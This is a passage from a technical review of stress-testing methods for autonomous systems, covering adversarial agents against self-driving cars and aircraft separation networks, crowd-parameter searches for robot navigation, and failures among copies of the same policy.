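The 2018 tests of a self-driving car at a crosswalk used a central network (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*). The car aimed for 25 miles per hour on a two-lane road with no other traffic. It followed the closest pedestrian on the road as if that person were a car ahead, and it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

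At each step the network receives the position and velocity of every pedestrian relative to the car. It then sets six disturbances per pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The reward is much like the one in the aircraft tests, with a failure bonus of zero, so a reward closer to zero means a more ordinary collision.

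| Scenario | Tree search, simulator steps | Network, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Network, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the near lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

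Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1 per cent of the tree search's simulator steps. That holds in the first and third scenarios, but the figure is 43 per cent in the second. The tree search figures are also the average of 100 searches multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single search took an average of 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps in the three scenarios. Compared with a single search, the network needs about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second, where the pedestrian only has to keep walking to be hit.

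The network has a clearer advantage in the quality of the failures it finds. Tree search picks a seed, and every seed produces at least some sensor noise, which adds up over the run. Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards without noise and got −71, −15 and −104, which were still worse than the network's.

The two-pedestrian scenario shows a drawback of drawing everyone's disturbances from one seed, as the tree search does. In its solution, the pedestrian who is not hit first walks straight and then accelerates hard for no benefit. With the central network, that pedestrian turns slightly at the start, which brings the other one closer to the car, and then walks on with almost no further disturbance.

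Adding the second pedestrian to the first scenario tripled the number of steps the tree search took and raised the number the network took by a quarter. Results for only one and two pedestrians can't show what would happen with ten. A network for 30 pedestrians would need only 120 inputs and 180 outputs, so its size would not be a problem. But the number of pedestrians is built into the network, so adding a 31st would require a new network. The network also has to learn separately for each pedestrian how dangerous a given position is.

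The 2018 network needed access to the simulator's internal state and a new training run for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* removed both requirements in 2019 by using a recurrent network. This network keeps a memory of the disturbances it has chosen and takes the starting positions and speeds as an additional input, but the number of pedestrians is still fixed.

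### Thirty aircraft on two crossing routes

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by telling them to change speed. Most of the aircraft in the simulation follow its instructions, and the rest are adversaries that share one policy.

The airspace has two routes that cross once. In each episode, 30 aircraft of the same type enter four to six minutes apart, so probably far fewer than 30 are present at any moment. No aircraft can leave its route. Every 12 seconds, each adversary slows down, holds its speed or accelerates. It observes its own speed, acceleration and position on the route, and similar information about the five nearest aircraft.

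Training works as follows:

1. Assign the roles at random, so that an adversary may fly ahead of a tested aircraft in one episode and behind it in the next. Earlier tests had kept the roles fixed, which lets a network memorise one arrangement.
2. Let each adversary choose its actions with its own copy of the network.
3. Pool the experience of all the adversaries and use it to update one central network with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that Lipkis and colleagues used for small drones.
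4. Copy the new network to every adversary and repeat.

After training, the copies run separately. They make different choices because they observe different surroundings.

Each adversary $i$ receives the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ \alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is its distance in nautical miles to the closest aircraft, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\delta$ keep the reward between 0 and 1.

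The formula has no likelihood term, so the search looks for many conflicts rather than the most likely one, which affects how realistic the conflicts are. It also doesn't distinguish between neighbours, so an adversary earns as much for approaching another adversary as for approaching a tested aircraft.

The formula may even discourage conflicts. Suppose the reward falls evenly from 1 at 3 miles to 0 at 10 miles. An adversary that stays 4 miles from another aircraft then receives 0.86 every 12 seconds, or 8.6 in two minutes. If it causes a conflict, it receives 1 and its run ends. Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem because it gives no reward for closeness until the run is over.

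#### The advantage over random behaviour

Guo and colleagues compared the trained adversaries with adversaries that chose among the three speed actions at random. They ran 200 episodes for each setting and counted the aircraft that came into conflict with another.

| Adversaries | Failed aircraft per episode, trained | Random | Share in conflicts between two tested aircraft, trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
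| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 9% | 14% |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 3% | 5% |

With one or two adversaries, training raises the number of failed aircraft by 70 to 80 per cent. With five, the advantage almost disappears.

Each adversary can cause about two failed aircraft, itself and the one it meets, because its run ends with its first conflict. A single trained adversary comes close to that limit, causing 1.84 failed aircraft per episode in conflicts with tested aircraft. Training with five adversaries seems to have gone badly, because five could cause about ten failed aircraft and so did not run out of aircraft to hit.

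Another experiment supports this explanation. Guo and colleagues added aircraft that had lost communication and held their speed. With five adversaries and one such aircraft among the 30, the trained adversaries caused 9.11 failed aircraft, against 5.56 for random ones. One aircraft holding its speed should not change the outcome that much. With two adversaries and one such aircraft, training did slightly worse than random behaviour (3.14 against 3.26), although it did much better with none or two of these aircraft. Both results would be explained if each setting had its own training run and some runs were unlucky. Repeating the training several times for each setting would test this, but the tables give a single value per setting and no uncertainties.

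#### Conflicts that no adversary takes part in

Conflicts between two tested aircraft are the most interesting result, because the adversaries can cause them only indirectly, for example by making one aircraft slow down in front of another. Without communication loss, trained adversaries caused about as many of these conflicts as random ones. Averaged over the three settings, 0.23 aircraft per episode failed this way with trained adversaries and 0.22 with random ones, though with five adversaries the random ones caused more.

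With communication loss, the trained adversaries caused more of these conflicts than the random ones in 9 of 12 settings, which Guo and colleagues describe as "almost all cases". A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 12 throws about 7 per cent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The totals across all 12 settings are more convincing. They correspond to roughly 300 such conflicts with trained adversaries and 190 with random ones, in 2,400 episodes each. That gap is too large to come from the choice of episodes, though luck in training could account for some of it.

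Guo and colleagues attribute conflicts between tested aircraft to central training, which they say encourages the adversaries to cooperate. The reward gives little support to this explanation, because an adversary earns nothing when two tested aircraft come into conflict unless it is close to one of them. These conflicts are probably a side effect of each adversary chasing its own target, much like the induced conflicts in drone traffic. Rewarding conflicts between tested aircraft would show whether the adversaries can learn to cause them deliberately, and a run without adversaries would show whether some of them happen without an attack.

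The failure totals also include conflicts that did not involve an adversary. With one adversary and ten aircraft that had lost communication, 8.09 aircraft failed per episode, but only 1.80 of them failed in conflicts involving the adversary.

Guo and colleagues also searched for airspeed limits that cause conflicts with no adversary present, which disturbs all the traffic at once.

### What sharing a policy solves

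The first benefit is a smaller network output. A shared policy needs three outputs, one for each speed action, however many adversaries there are. A central network that scored every combination of actions would need 243 outputs for five adversaries and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ for 30. Each episode also yields more experience, because five adversaries supply five sets of observations and actions to the same network.

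Engineers can also add adversaries after training by copying the policy network to more aircraft. But a policy trained alone has never encountered another adversary, so five copies of it will attack separately instead of coordinating.

Training must handle agents that enter and leave. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), which trains cars to cooperate at an intersection, uses the same scheme of pooled experience and separate decisions. Because cars come and go, neighbouring entries in a batch of training data may belong to different cars, so the method cannot link a car's successive time steps by their position in the batch. A stress test with aircraft entering a sector has the same difficulty.

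Sharing does not remove the limit on input size. An adversary that sees only the five nearest aircraft cannot react to the sixth, even if that aircraft is about to set off a chain of events. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) describes the same limit in early learned systems for keeping aircraft apart, which padded unused inputs and could not handle more aircraft than they had inputs for. Later systems use attention, which accepts any number of aircraft and would also work for adversaries.

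### Which adversary caused the failure?

If three adversaries are present at a crash, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which of them to reward. Rewarding all three reinforces the behavior of an adversary that did nothing to help cause the crash, but if only the closest one is rewarded, a driver that started the crash by braking two cars ahead learns nothing from it.

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, assigns credit by rerunning the scene after a failure with the tested car and one adversary at a time. Any adversary that can cause the failure alone is a class 1 contributor. The algorithm then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and can go on to larger groups. This reverses the removal test by starting with one adversary and adding others. For groups of up to two, it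 takes at most 15 reruns with five adversaries and 465 with 30. Wachi recommends keeping the groups small and argues that the limit rarely matters because accidents usually involve few cars.

The contributors then share the reward according to how close they came to the tested car. A driver two cars ahead would count as a contributor but receive less than the car that was hit.

Wachi also had to stop the adversaries from all ramming the tested car. Each one receives a *personal reward* for its own goal, such as reaching its destination safely and quickly, and loses that reward if it crashes. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) criticises an earlier design of this kind for keeping the adversaries from exploring many interactions and ruling out many scenarios in which the tested car would be at fault. It instead rewards the adversaries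 according to who is responsible for the accident.

### A moving target

During training, each adversary faces a tested system that stays fixed and other adversaries that change. As with separate tree searches for each driver, the best choice for car A in the squeeze depends on how often B speeds up. When B's policy changes, A's earlier experience may be misleading. A central network avoids this problem because a single learner controls both cars. With a shared policy, every update changes all the adversaries at once.

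A common remedy is to train with a *critic*, a second network that takes every agent's observations and actions as input and estimates how well things will go from there. It can distinguish a run in which A braked and B sped up from one in which only A braked. The critic is needed only during training, so afterwards each adversary can act on its own observations. Wachi used MADDPG, an algorithm of this type that gives each agent its own policy network.

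Adding adversaries can still make the result worse. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (*AED*, 2025) trained two or three adversarial cars with a shared policy and measured how often they caused a given type of accident for which the tested car was responsible. On a simulated motorway, a third adversary raised the rate of rear-end collisions against all three driving policies, in one case from 61 to 96 per cent. But against one of these, a learned policy, the rate of collisions during a right lane change fell from 100 to 12 per cent. The master's thesis *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that learning with several agents uncovers complex accidents but takes more computing power.

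### Settling on one kind of failure

Qiu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning tends to converge on the most probable failure. Once the adversaries have found a reliable way to cause a crash, they have little incentive to try others. Sharing one policy probably makes this worse, because every adversary learns the same behavior.

They compared two training methods on three types of accident: left lane-change collisions, right lane-change collisions, and rear-end collisions. The older method, which uses one hand-designed reward, typically found one or two types in three training runs. Their own method found all three or came close. It uses a language model to write a separate reward function for each type, then trains a separate set of adversaries with each. The language model writes six versions for each type, and a human evaluator watches videos of the resulting accidents and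 picks the best. Another model learns from examples to penalise accidents of the wrong type.

The comparison favours the new method by design, because each of its runs targeted a different type of failure while the older method repeated the same reward. It shows that separate training runs with separate goals can prevent the collapse, but only for failures that someone has named in advance. The new method's performance also varied by setting, and at a simulated roundabout none of its success rates exceeded 25 per cent.

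### Team learning with a rule-based finish

In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) trained adversaries to surround the tested car, an easier goal than searching for rare crashes. They trained the adversaries (three by default) with MADDPG in a simplified world without roads, where a stand-in for the tested car tries to escape. The adversaries were rewarded first for approaching the stand-in and then for forming a ring around it. The ring is complete when the triangles that the car forms with each pair of neighbouring adversaries have a total area equal to the area of the ring, which means the car is inside. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card.

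In the full driving simulator, fixed rules translate the network's movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes. When an adversary comes close to the tested car, a *fuzzer* takes over that adversary. A fuzzer is a program that tries many semi-random inputs to provoke a fault. This one runs a short script based on US records of what drivers do just before crashes. In one script, the adversary moves into the tested car's lane and then, with equal probability, slows down, brakes or changes lanes again. When the script ends, control can return to the network.

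Liang and Zheng compared this with several baselines, including adversaries that learned independently. The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation on four-lane roads, with a rule-based driver as the system under test.

| Road | Team learning and fuzzer | Independent learning | Random manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
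| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| T-intersection | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Circular | 14.9% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Intersection | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Mixed | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement of up to 136.2 per cent reported in the abstract is for the T-intersection. The average over the seven roads is about 60 per cent. Coordination added almost nothing at the merge, where the road itself brings the cars together.

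Results like these are hard to compare because each study measures something different. Liang and Zheng count crashes and abnormal manoeuvres by the tested car that involve at least two nearby vehicles, a definition that suits adversaries trained to surround it. Qiu and colleagues count only accidents that are the tested car's fault. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains one or several adversaries against rule-based drivers, measures how far the drivers' total reward falls.

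Industry engineers who reviewed testing methods in *From Research to Practice* (2026) found MARL-OT highly relevant because they are moving their own tests from fixed scenarios to traffic that reacts to the tested car.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from teamwork. Liang and Zheng say that the independent adversaries used the same translation into manoeuvres, but do not say whether those adversaries also used the fuzzer. The scripts alone may therefore account for some of the gap. Either giving the independent adversaries the same fuzzer or running the trained team without it would settle the question.

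## Disturbing a whole crowd or traffic stream

The trained adversaries in the 30-aircraft sector each made a new decision every 12 seconds. An engineer can instead let every aircraft, driver or pedestrian behave normally and search over a few *population-level parameters*, settings that change everyone's behaviour at once. Typical choices are arrival rate, density, the average and spread of desired speeds, reaction delay and the share of agents who ignore the rules.

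When the search sets population-level parameters, the number of variables does not depend on the number of agents. The central network at the crosswalk set six disturbances per pedestrian at each step, so 30 pedestrians over 20 steps would need 3,600 numbers. A search over seven population-level parameters sets seven numbers per run, whether there are 30 pedestrians or 300. It can also find failures that need many small deviations, such as a traffic jam that no small group of drivers could cause. The simulation still slows down as the crowd grows.

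### The social force model

Many tests of robots among pedestrians use the *social force model*, which moves each person as if forces were pushing on a particle. In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described these forces as a measure of a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. The preferred velocity $w_\alpha$ of pedestrian $\alpha$ changes according to

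$$\frac{dw_\alpha}{dt} = \frac{v^0_\alpha e_\alpha - v_\alpha}{\tau} + \sum_{\beta} c_{\alpha\beta}\, f_{\alpha\beta} + \sum_{B} f_{\alpha B} + \text{attraction} + \text{fluctuations}.$$

- The first term pulls the actual velocity $v_\alpha$ towards the desired speed $v^0_\alpha$ in the direction $e_\alpha$ of the destination. The relaxation time $\tau$ sets how quickly this happens.
- Every other pedestrian $\beta$ pushes $\alpha$ away with a force $f_{\alpha\beta}$. The weight $c_{\alpha\beta}$ is 1 for people within the field of view and 0.5 for people outside it.
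- Walls and other borders $B$ also push pedestrians away, while friends or shop windows attract them.
- The fluctuations are random changes in behaviour.

The actual velocity equals the preferred one, up to a maximum speed. For a standing person at distance $r$, the repulsion has the strength

$$|f_{\alpha\beta}| = \frac{V^0}{\sigma}\, e^{-r/\sigma}.$$

For a walking person, the model stretches the zone of repulsion in the direction of travel, to leave room for the next step. A search would set some of these parameters:

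| Parameter | Published value | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean desired speed | 1.34 m/s | everyone walks faster and closer to others |
| Standard deviation of desired speeds | 0.26 m/s | more overtaking |
| Relaxation time $\tau$ | 0.5 s | less aggressive walking |
| Repulsion strength $V^0$ | 2.1 m²/s² | people keep further apart |
| Repulsion range $\sigma$ | 0.3 m | people react from further away |
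| Size of the fluctuations | 0 | less predictable walking |

The search could also set the density and the share of pedestrians who make way for the robot.

A pedestrian who walks straight up to a standing person stops where the repulsion balances the pull of $v^0/\tau$, so the stopping distance depends on several parameters together. With the published values, the pedestrian stops 0.29 metres from the other person's centre. Doubling the repulsion strength increases this to 0.50 metres. Doubling the desired speed or halving the relaxation time reduces it to 0.08 metres, at which the two bodies would overlap. This version of the model allows overlap because it treats people as points. A search without limits on the parameters could therefore report failures in crowds that cannot exist.

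Kretz, Lohmiller and Sukennik (2018), in *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model*, explain why the model's parameters are hard to set. Most have no immediate meaning, one parameter can affect several aspects of walking, and one aspect can depend on several parameters. The values also differ between versions of the model, so an engineer cannot copy limits from one to another. For example, *Investigation of Pedestrian Dynamics in Circle Antipode Experiments* (2018) uses a later version with a repulsion strength of 2,000 newtons and a range of 0.08 metres.

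The model can produce group behaviour that its rules for individual pedestrians don't specify. In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, people walking in opposite directions formed lanes, and two groups at a narrow door took turns passing through. A robot could fail because a lane blocks its way, even if every pedestrian in the lane behaves normally.

### Airspeed limits in the 30-aircraft sector

Guo and colleagues searched over the settings of the sector where they had tested their adversaries. Every aircraft ran the tested system, and none lost communication. One search varied the minimum airspeed from its normal 156 knots up to 280, and another also varied the maximum from its normal 346 knots down to 300. The tested system can only change speeds, so narrower limits leave it less room to keep aircraft apart.

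A third search varied the minimum airspeed and the number of adversaries. The table gives the highest average number of aircraft per episode that came into conflict with another aircraft.

| What the search varied | Search | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum airspeed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum airspeed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum airspeed and number of adversaries | 7.00 | 4.80 |

All three searches use *Bayesian optimisation*, which suits slow experiments with few variables. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the number of failures at every untried setting, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It next tries the setting with the highest value of $\mu + k\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the prediction and $\sigma$ here is its uncertainty. The constant $k$ sets how much the search explores. It then updates the model with the new result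 and repeats.

The airspeed limits probably matter a lot. With the normal limits and one aircraft behaving randomly, conflicts between tested aircraft accounted for 0.17 failed aircraft per episode. Changing both limits raised this to 5.40, about as many as five trained adversaries caused with the normal limits (5.30).

However, the 5.30 is an average over 200 episodes, while the 5.40 is the best result among many settings. All six values in the table are multiples of 0.2, which would fit 5 or 10 episodes per setting. With so few episodes, the highest result is partly luck, and rerunning the winning settings on new episodes would show how much. Guo and colleagues also do not report which limits caused the most failures, which an engineer would most want to know.

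### Does the outer search do more than add adversaries?

The third search has two levels. Before each test, an outer search picks the minimum airspeed and the number of adversaries (one, two or five). During the test, the trained network flies the adversaries. The score does not penalize adding adversaries, which favors picking five at any airspeed.

The best result of the two-level search was 7.00, higher than the 5.30 that five trained adversaries averaged with the normal limits. The minimum airspeed may explain the difference, but so could a lucky set of episodes or a luckier training run, since luck in training may have affected the earlier results.

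The random baseline does not settle the question, because it randomized both the settings and the adversaries' actions. Its best result, 4.80, is below the 5.20 that five randomly behaving adversaries averaged with the normal limits, so it gives no sign that a higher minimum airspeed makes adversaries more dangerous. The higher minimum may even have prevented some conflicts by stopping adversaries from slowing down as much.

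A fair test would fix the number of adversaries and compare the best minimum airspeed with the normal one. Another solution is to add a penalty for each adversary. Suppose each of the 30 aircraft misbehaves independently with probability 0.001. Exactly one misbehaves with probability 0.029, and exactly five with probability $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$, so the log-probabilities are −3.5 and −22.7. One trained adversary already causes a conflict in about nine out of ten episodes. A search that gave every failing run the same bonus and penalized unlikely runs would therefore pick one adversary. The minimum airspeed would matter only if it allowed a conflict with less unusual flying.

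### Robots and vehicles in simulated crowds

Most published tests of robots in crowds vary one parameter at a time instead of searching for failures. In *SNAP*, Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested a walking robot among pedestrians who follow the social force model, with 500 runs per setting. The robot's success rate fell from 82.0 to 73.2 per cent as the number of pedestrians rose from 10 to 16. With 13 pedestrians, it fell from 84.4 to 45.2 per cent as their speed rose from 0.5 to 1.3 metres per second. The robot sees only a 5 by 5 metre square around itself, so a pedestrian walking straight at it at 1.3 metres per second reaches it within two seconds of coming into view. That speed is close to the social force model's published average, so the crowd that caused the most failures was walking at a normal pace.

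Wolfram and colleagues did not combine the largest crowd with the fastest one. Testing every combination becomes impractical as parameters are added. Seven parameters with five values each give 78,125 settings, or about 39 million runs at 500 runs per setting. An optimiser can skip most of them. The computation required no longer grows exponentially with the number of agents, but it does with the number of parameters.

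In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed a robot among 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square and changed the crowd in three ways. In the original crowd, pedestrians follow ORCA, a rule by which each one adjusts its velocity assuming the others will do the same. The table gives the success rates of three learned controllers.

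| Controller | Original crowd | 20% can walk at 2 m/s | Social force model | Tight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++, an earlier method | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Their network without uncertainty estimates | 92.7% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 71.1% |
| Their full method | 96.9% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

Switching to the social force model made the task easier for all three controllers, so a stress test that uses only this model may be too lenient. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) reports similar weak points for a robot that follows a person, which is most likely to fail in dense, fast crowds and when pedestrians turn suddenly or walk in close groups.

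Other tests suggest further parameters to vary and ranges for them. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) varies the density from 0.01 to 1.0 people per square metre, and *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) varies the share of pedestrians who make way for the robot. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), no pedestrians make way. That paper also notes that pedestrians can create a leaky corner by jointly closing every escape route. Raising the density is an easy way to make such situations more common.

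*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ranking of three robot controllers changes when only the crowd changes. Each pedestrian has seven parameters, including a preferred speed of 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second, a reaction delay of 0.15 to 1.2 seconds and a willingness to yield. Tan and colleagues set these parameters by having a language model answer questions about meeting a robot on behalf of 600 invented people. They then ran the same scenes with eight different crowds, for a total of 7,488 robot runs.

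Giving 202 of these people a deadline reversed 8.6 per cent of the comparisons between two controllers when they were judged by the robot's travel time, and 23.9 per cent when they were judged by the delay of the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. But Tan and colleagues did not calibrate the crowds against real people, and the results depend heavily on the model of pedestrian movement. In a smaller test on four of the crowds, 10.5 per cent of the comparisons by average delay reversed with one model and 35.2 per cent with another.

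For cars, extra traffic may barely raise the collision rate once a search steers one vehicle. *ScenePilot* (2026) added 30 and then 50 ordinary vehicles around its adversary at a left turn, and the average collision rate rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Ordinary simulated traffic may also be too careful to crash. In the Hong Kong simulations of *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, no collisions occurred when every vehicle followed the default driving model, but 85 per cent of searches produced one when the search steered a single vehicle. If simulated drivers always brake in time, changing the traffic density will not reveal a crash, and the engineer has to add parameters such as inattention.

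A failure can also be a missed deadline. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated a drone traffic system in which a sudden airspace restriction forces 40 planned flights to replan. An adaptive stress test of this system would search over the time window in which the requests arrive. With a window of 30 seconds, the slowest 5 per cent of conflict checks took nearly 30 seconds or longer. A drone already in the air has only 60 seconds to replan before it must declare a contingency. Each newly accepted plan can force the other checks to start again, so the delay comes from the number of requests rather than anything unusual in any one of them.

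### What the search gives up

A population-level search cannot choose which pedestrian does something odd, or when. Suppose a robot fails only if the person beside it turns suddenly in one particular second, and each pedestrian turns suddenly in 1 per cent of seconds. The failure then happens in 1 per cent of runs. Raising the rate to 10 per cent makes the failure ten times as common, but in a crowd of 30, about three people turn suddenly every second. A search that steers individuals would make only the person beside the robot turn.

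Coordination between two agents is even harder to reach. In the squeeze, car A has to brake and car B has to speed up in the same step, each with probability 0.001. Even if the search makes both manoeuvres ten times as common for every driver, the combination happens only once in 10,000 attempts, and the rest of the traffic becomes erratic.

The path likelihood also loses its meaning, because the search changes the probabilities from which it is calculated. A run that is ordinary in the chosen crowd may be extremely unlikely in a real one. To repair this, the engineer can give the setting $\theta$, the list of all population-level parameters, a probability $p(\theta)$ of its own. The log-likelihood of a run becomes

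$$\log p(\theta) + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

The search counts the probability of the setting once, as it did for the cloudburst that made many drivers brake. Helbing and Molnár's simulations have no fluctuations, so the probability of the starting positions and of each person's desired speed replaces the sum over time steps.

### Estimating how likely a crowd is

Engineers can estimate $p(\theta)$ from recorded movements. *Parameter Estimation of Social Forces in Crowd Dynamics Models* (2014) estimates probability distributions for the desired speed and the repulsion from walls, using about 1,500 recorded paths. These are all paths of people walking alone, so they contain no information about repulsion between people. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) describes how to calibrate the repulsion between people from video. The simulation moves one pedestrian for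 a short time while everyone else follows their recorded path, and the engineer compares the simulated path with the real one. Kretz and colleagues relate the parameters to maximum density and maximum flow of people. An engineer could measure these quantities and assign probabilities to them directly.

The engineer needs data on differences between crowds as well as between individuals. If 30 people choose their speeds independently, with a mean of 1.34 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.26, their average exceeds 1.6 only about once in 50 million crowds. But commuters who are all late for the same train walk fast together. Speeds recorded on one afternoon are not enough to estimate how often that happens, so the data must come from many times and places.

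Even with a fixed setting, the starting positions and other random draws differ from run to run, so the outcomes form a distribution. An invented example with a delivery robot shows how this affects the search.

| Crowd | Share of trips | Failures per trip | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Rush hour | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| Evacuation | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

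A search for the highest failure rate picks the evacuation, but most failures happen in the rush hour. It takes many rollouts to discover this. Ten rollouts of the rush-hour crowd contain no failures 99 per cent of the time, while ten of the evacuation contain at least one 40 per cent of the time. Estimating the rush-hour rate to within 30 per cent takes about 30 failures, or 30,000 rollouts. The same estimate for the ordinary crowd takes 3 million rollouts.

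Near misses are much more common than failures, so they can help the engineer decide which settings to simulate most. The engineer can run a few hundred rollouts for each setting, rank the settings by their share of trips times their near-miss rate, and use most of the remaining rollouts on the top few. Those final rollouts need new random draws, or the luck that put a setting at the top of the ranking will also inflate its estimated failure rate.

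## Many copies of the same policy

A company that sells delivery robots or runs a taxi service puts many copies of one policy on the same streets, where they meet one another. In the crowd tests, a single robot moved among simulated people who behaved differently from it. A policy can pass every test of that kind and still fail when it meets a copy of itself, because two copies can get into situations that other traffic rarely creates.

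Early experience on the road provides little evidence about meetings between copies of the same policy. If copies make up a share $f$ of all cars and cars meet at random, $f^2$ of all two-car meetings are between copies. That is one meeting in 10,000 when copies are 1 per cent of traffic, and one in 25 when they are 20 per cent.

### How copies fail together

Copies of the same policy share blind spots. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road and collide only if neither notices the other. Each misses an oncoming car with probability 0.01. If the misses are independent, both cars miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If every miss comes from a condition that affects both cars, such as a kind of fog in which the software never detects oncoming cars, both miss with probability 0.01, a hundred times higher.

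Most cases probably lie in between. Let $q$ be the probability that the software misses the other car in a given scene. The probability that two copies both miss is the average of $q^2$ over all scenes. If the software misses half the time in 2 per cent of scenes and never in the rest, each car misses with probability 0.01, but both miss with probability 0.005. Testing one car gives a miss probability of 0.01 in all three cases. The same arithmetic applies to copies of a language model that check one another's work.

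According to InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog*, one morning fog stopped five cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and they blocked a residential street in San Francisco. Stopping may have been sensible for each car, but all five stopped in the same place.

Copies also make the same choice when they face the same situation. Suppose a policy waits three seconds at a junction to let the other car go first. Human drivers nearly always go within that time, so the policy passes its tests. If two copies arrive together, both wait three seconds, both start, each brakes because the other is moving, and then both wait again.

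Random choices help, but making it less likely that both cars go at once also makes them wait longer. If each copy goes with probability 0.5 in each round, the wait is short, but both cars go at once in a third of meetings. With probability 0.1, that happens in only 5 per cent of meetings, but the cars wait more than five rounds on average.

Oscillation occurs when both copies correct the same error. Two drones fly side by side, 40 metres apart, and the policy aims for 50. If only one drone reacts, it moves 10 metres away and the gap becomes 50. If both react, each moves 10 metres and the gap becomes 60. Both then move back, and the gap returns to 40. If the policy corrects a share $g$ of the error at a time, each step multiplies the error by $1-g$ when one drone reacts and by $1-2g$ when both do. With $g = 1.2$, the error shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step next to a drone that flies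 straight, but grows by 40 per cent next to a copy.

A policy may also rely on predictions it learned from a population that behaves differently from its copies. Suppose it learned from human traffic that a car slowing near a merge is letting it in, which is true of human drivers 95 per cent of the time. Its copies slow at every merge as a precaution, then continue without letting it in. If copies make up a tenth of the slowing cars it meets there, the prediction fails in 14.5 per cent of cases instead of 5.

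### Searching without an adversary

When every agent runs the system under test, the search has no other driver to steer. It can set only the starting arrangement, the timing and the noise, such as sensor errors or gusts. The problem for adaptive stress testing becomes

$$\max_{s_0,\,x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $s_0$ includes every agent's position and start time, and $x_t$ contains only noise. As with the drones' avoidance software, the copies' own manoeuvres carry no penalty. Any agent's failure counts, so with six cars the search has to watch 15 pairs, and the miss distance is the smallest distance over all of them. Guo and colleagues also counted conflicts between tested aircraft, but with adversaries present in the same sector.

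*Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of testing driving software against itself. Huai and colleagues ran a copy of Baidu's Apollo in every vehicle to avoid crashes that were the other driver's fault. When two copies crash, at least one must have broken a rule or made a poor decision. A genetic algorithm varied the cars' routes and start times, the pedestrians and the traffic lights, and could add or remove cars. It found 123 violations, which Huai and colleagues sorted into eight types of bug. The developers accepted a fix for one type.

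Each copy received the exact positions of the others instead of detecting them with its own sensors, so the method cannot find perception errors that the copies share. It searched for collisions, routing failures and breaches of stop signs and signals, so it could miss cases where two copies block a junction by yielding to each other, which breaks no rule.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, searched for such blockages. They define a *deadlock* as a scene in which a group of cars waits in a circle, each for the next. Their detector works without access to the driving policy's internals. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stood almost still for five seconds and its predicted path before stopping conflicts with the second's. It reports a deadlock when the arrows form a closed loop.

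For runs without a deadlock, a score replaces the miss distance. The score is higher when many paths cross and two cars reach a crossing slowly and at nearly the same time. The search then shifts start times so that the two cars arrive closer together. If they reach the crossing after 8 and 12 seconds, the search starts the early car two seconds later and the late car two seconds earlier. It can also add cars on routes that cross more of the other routes.

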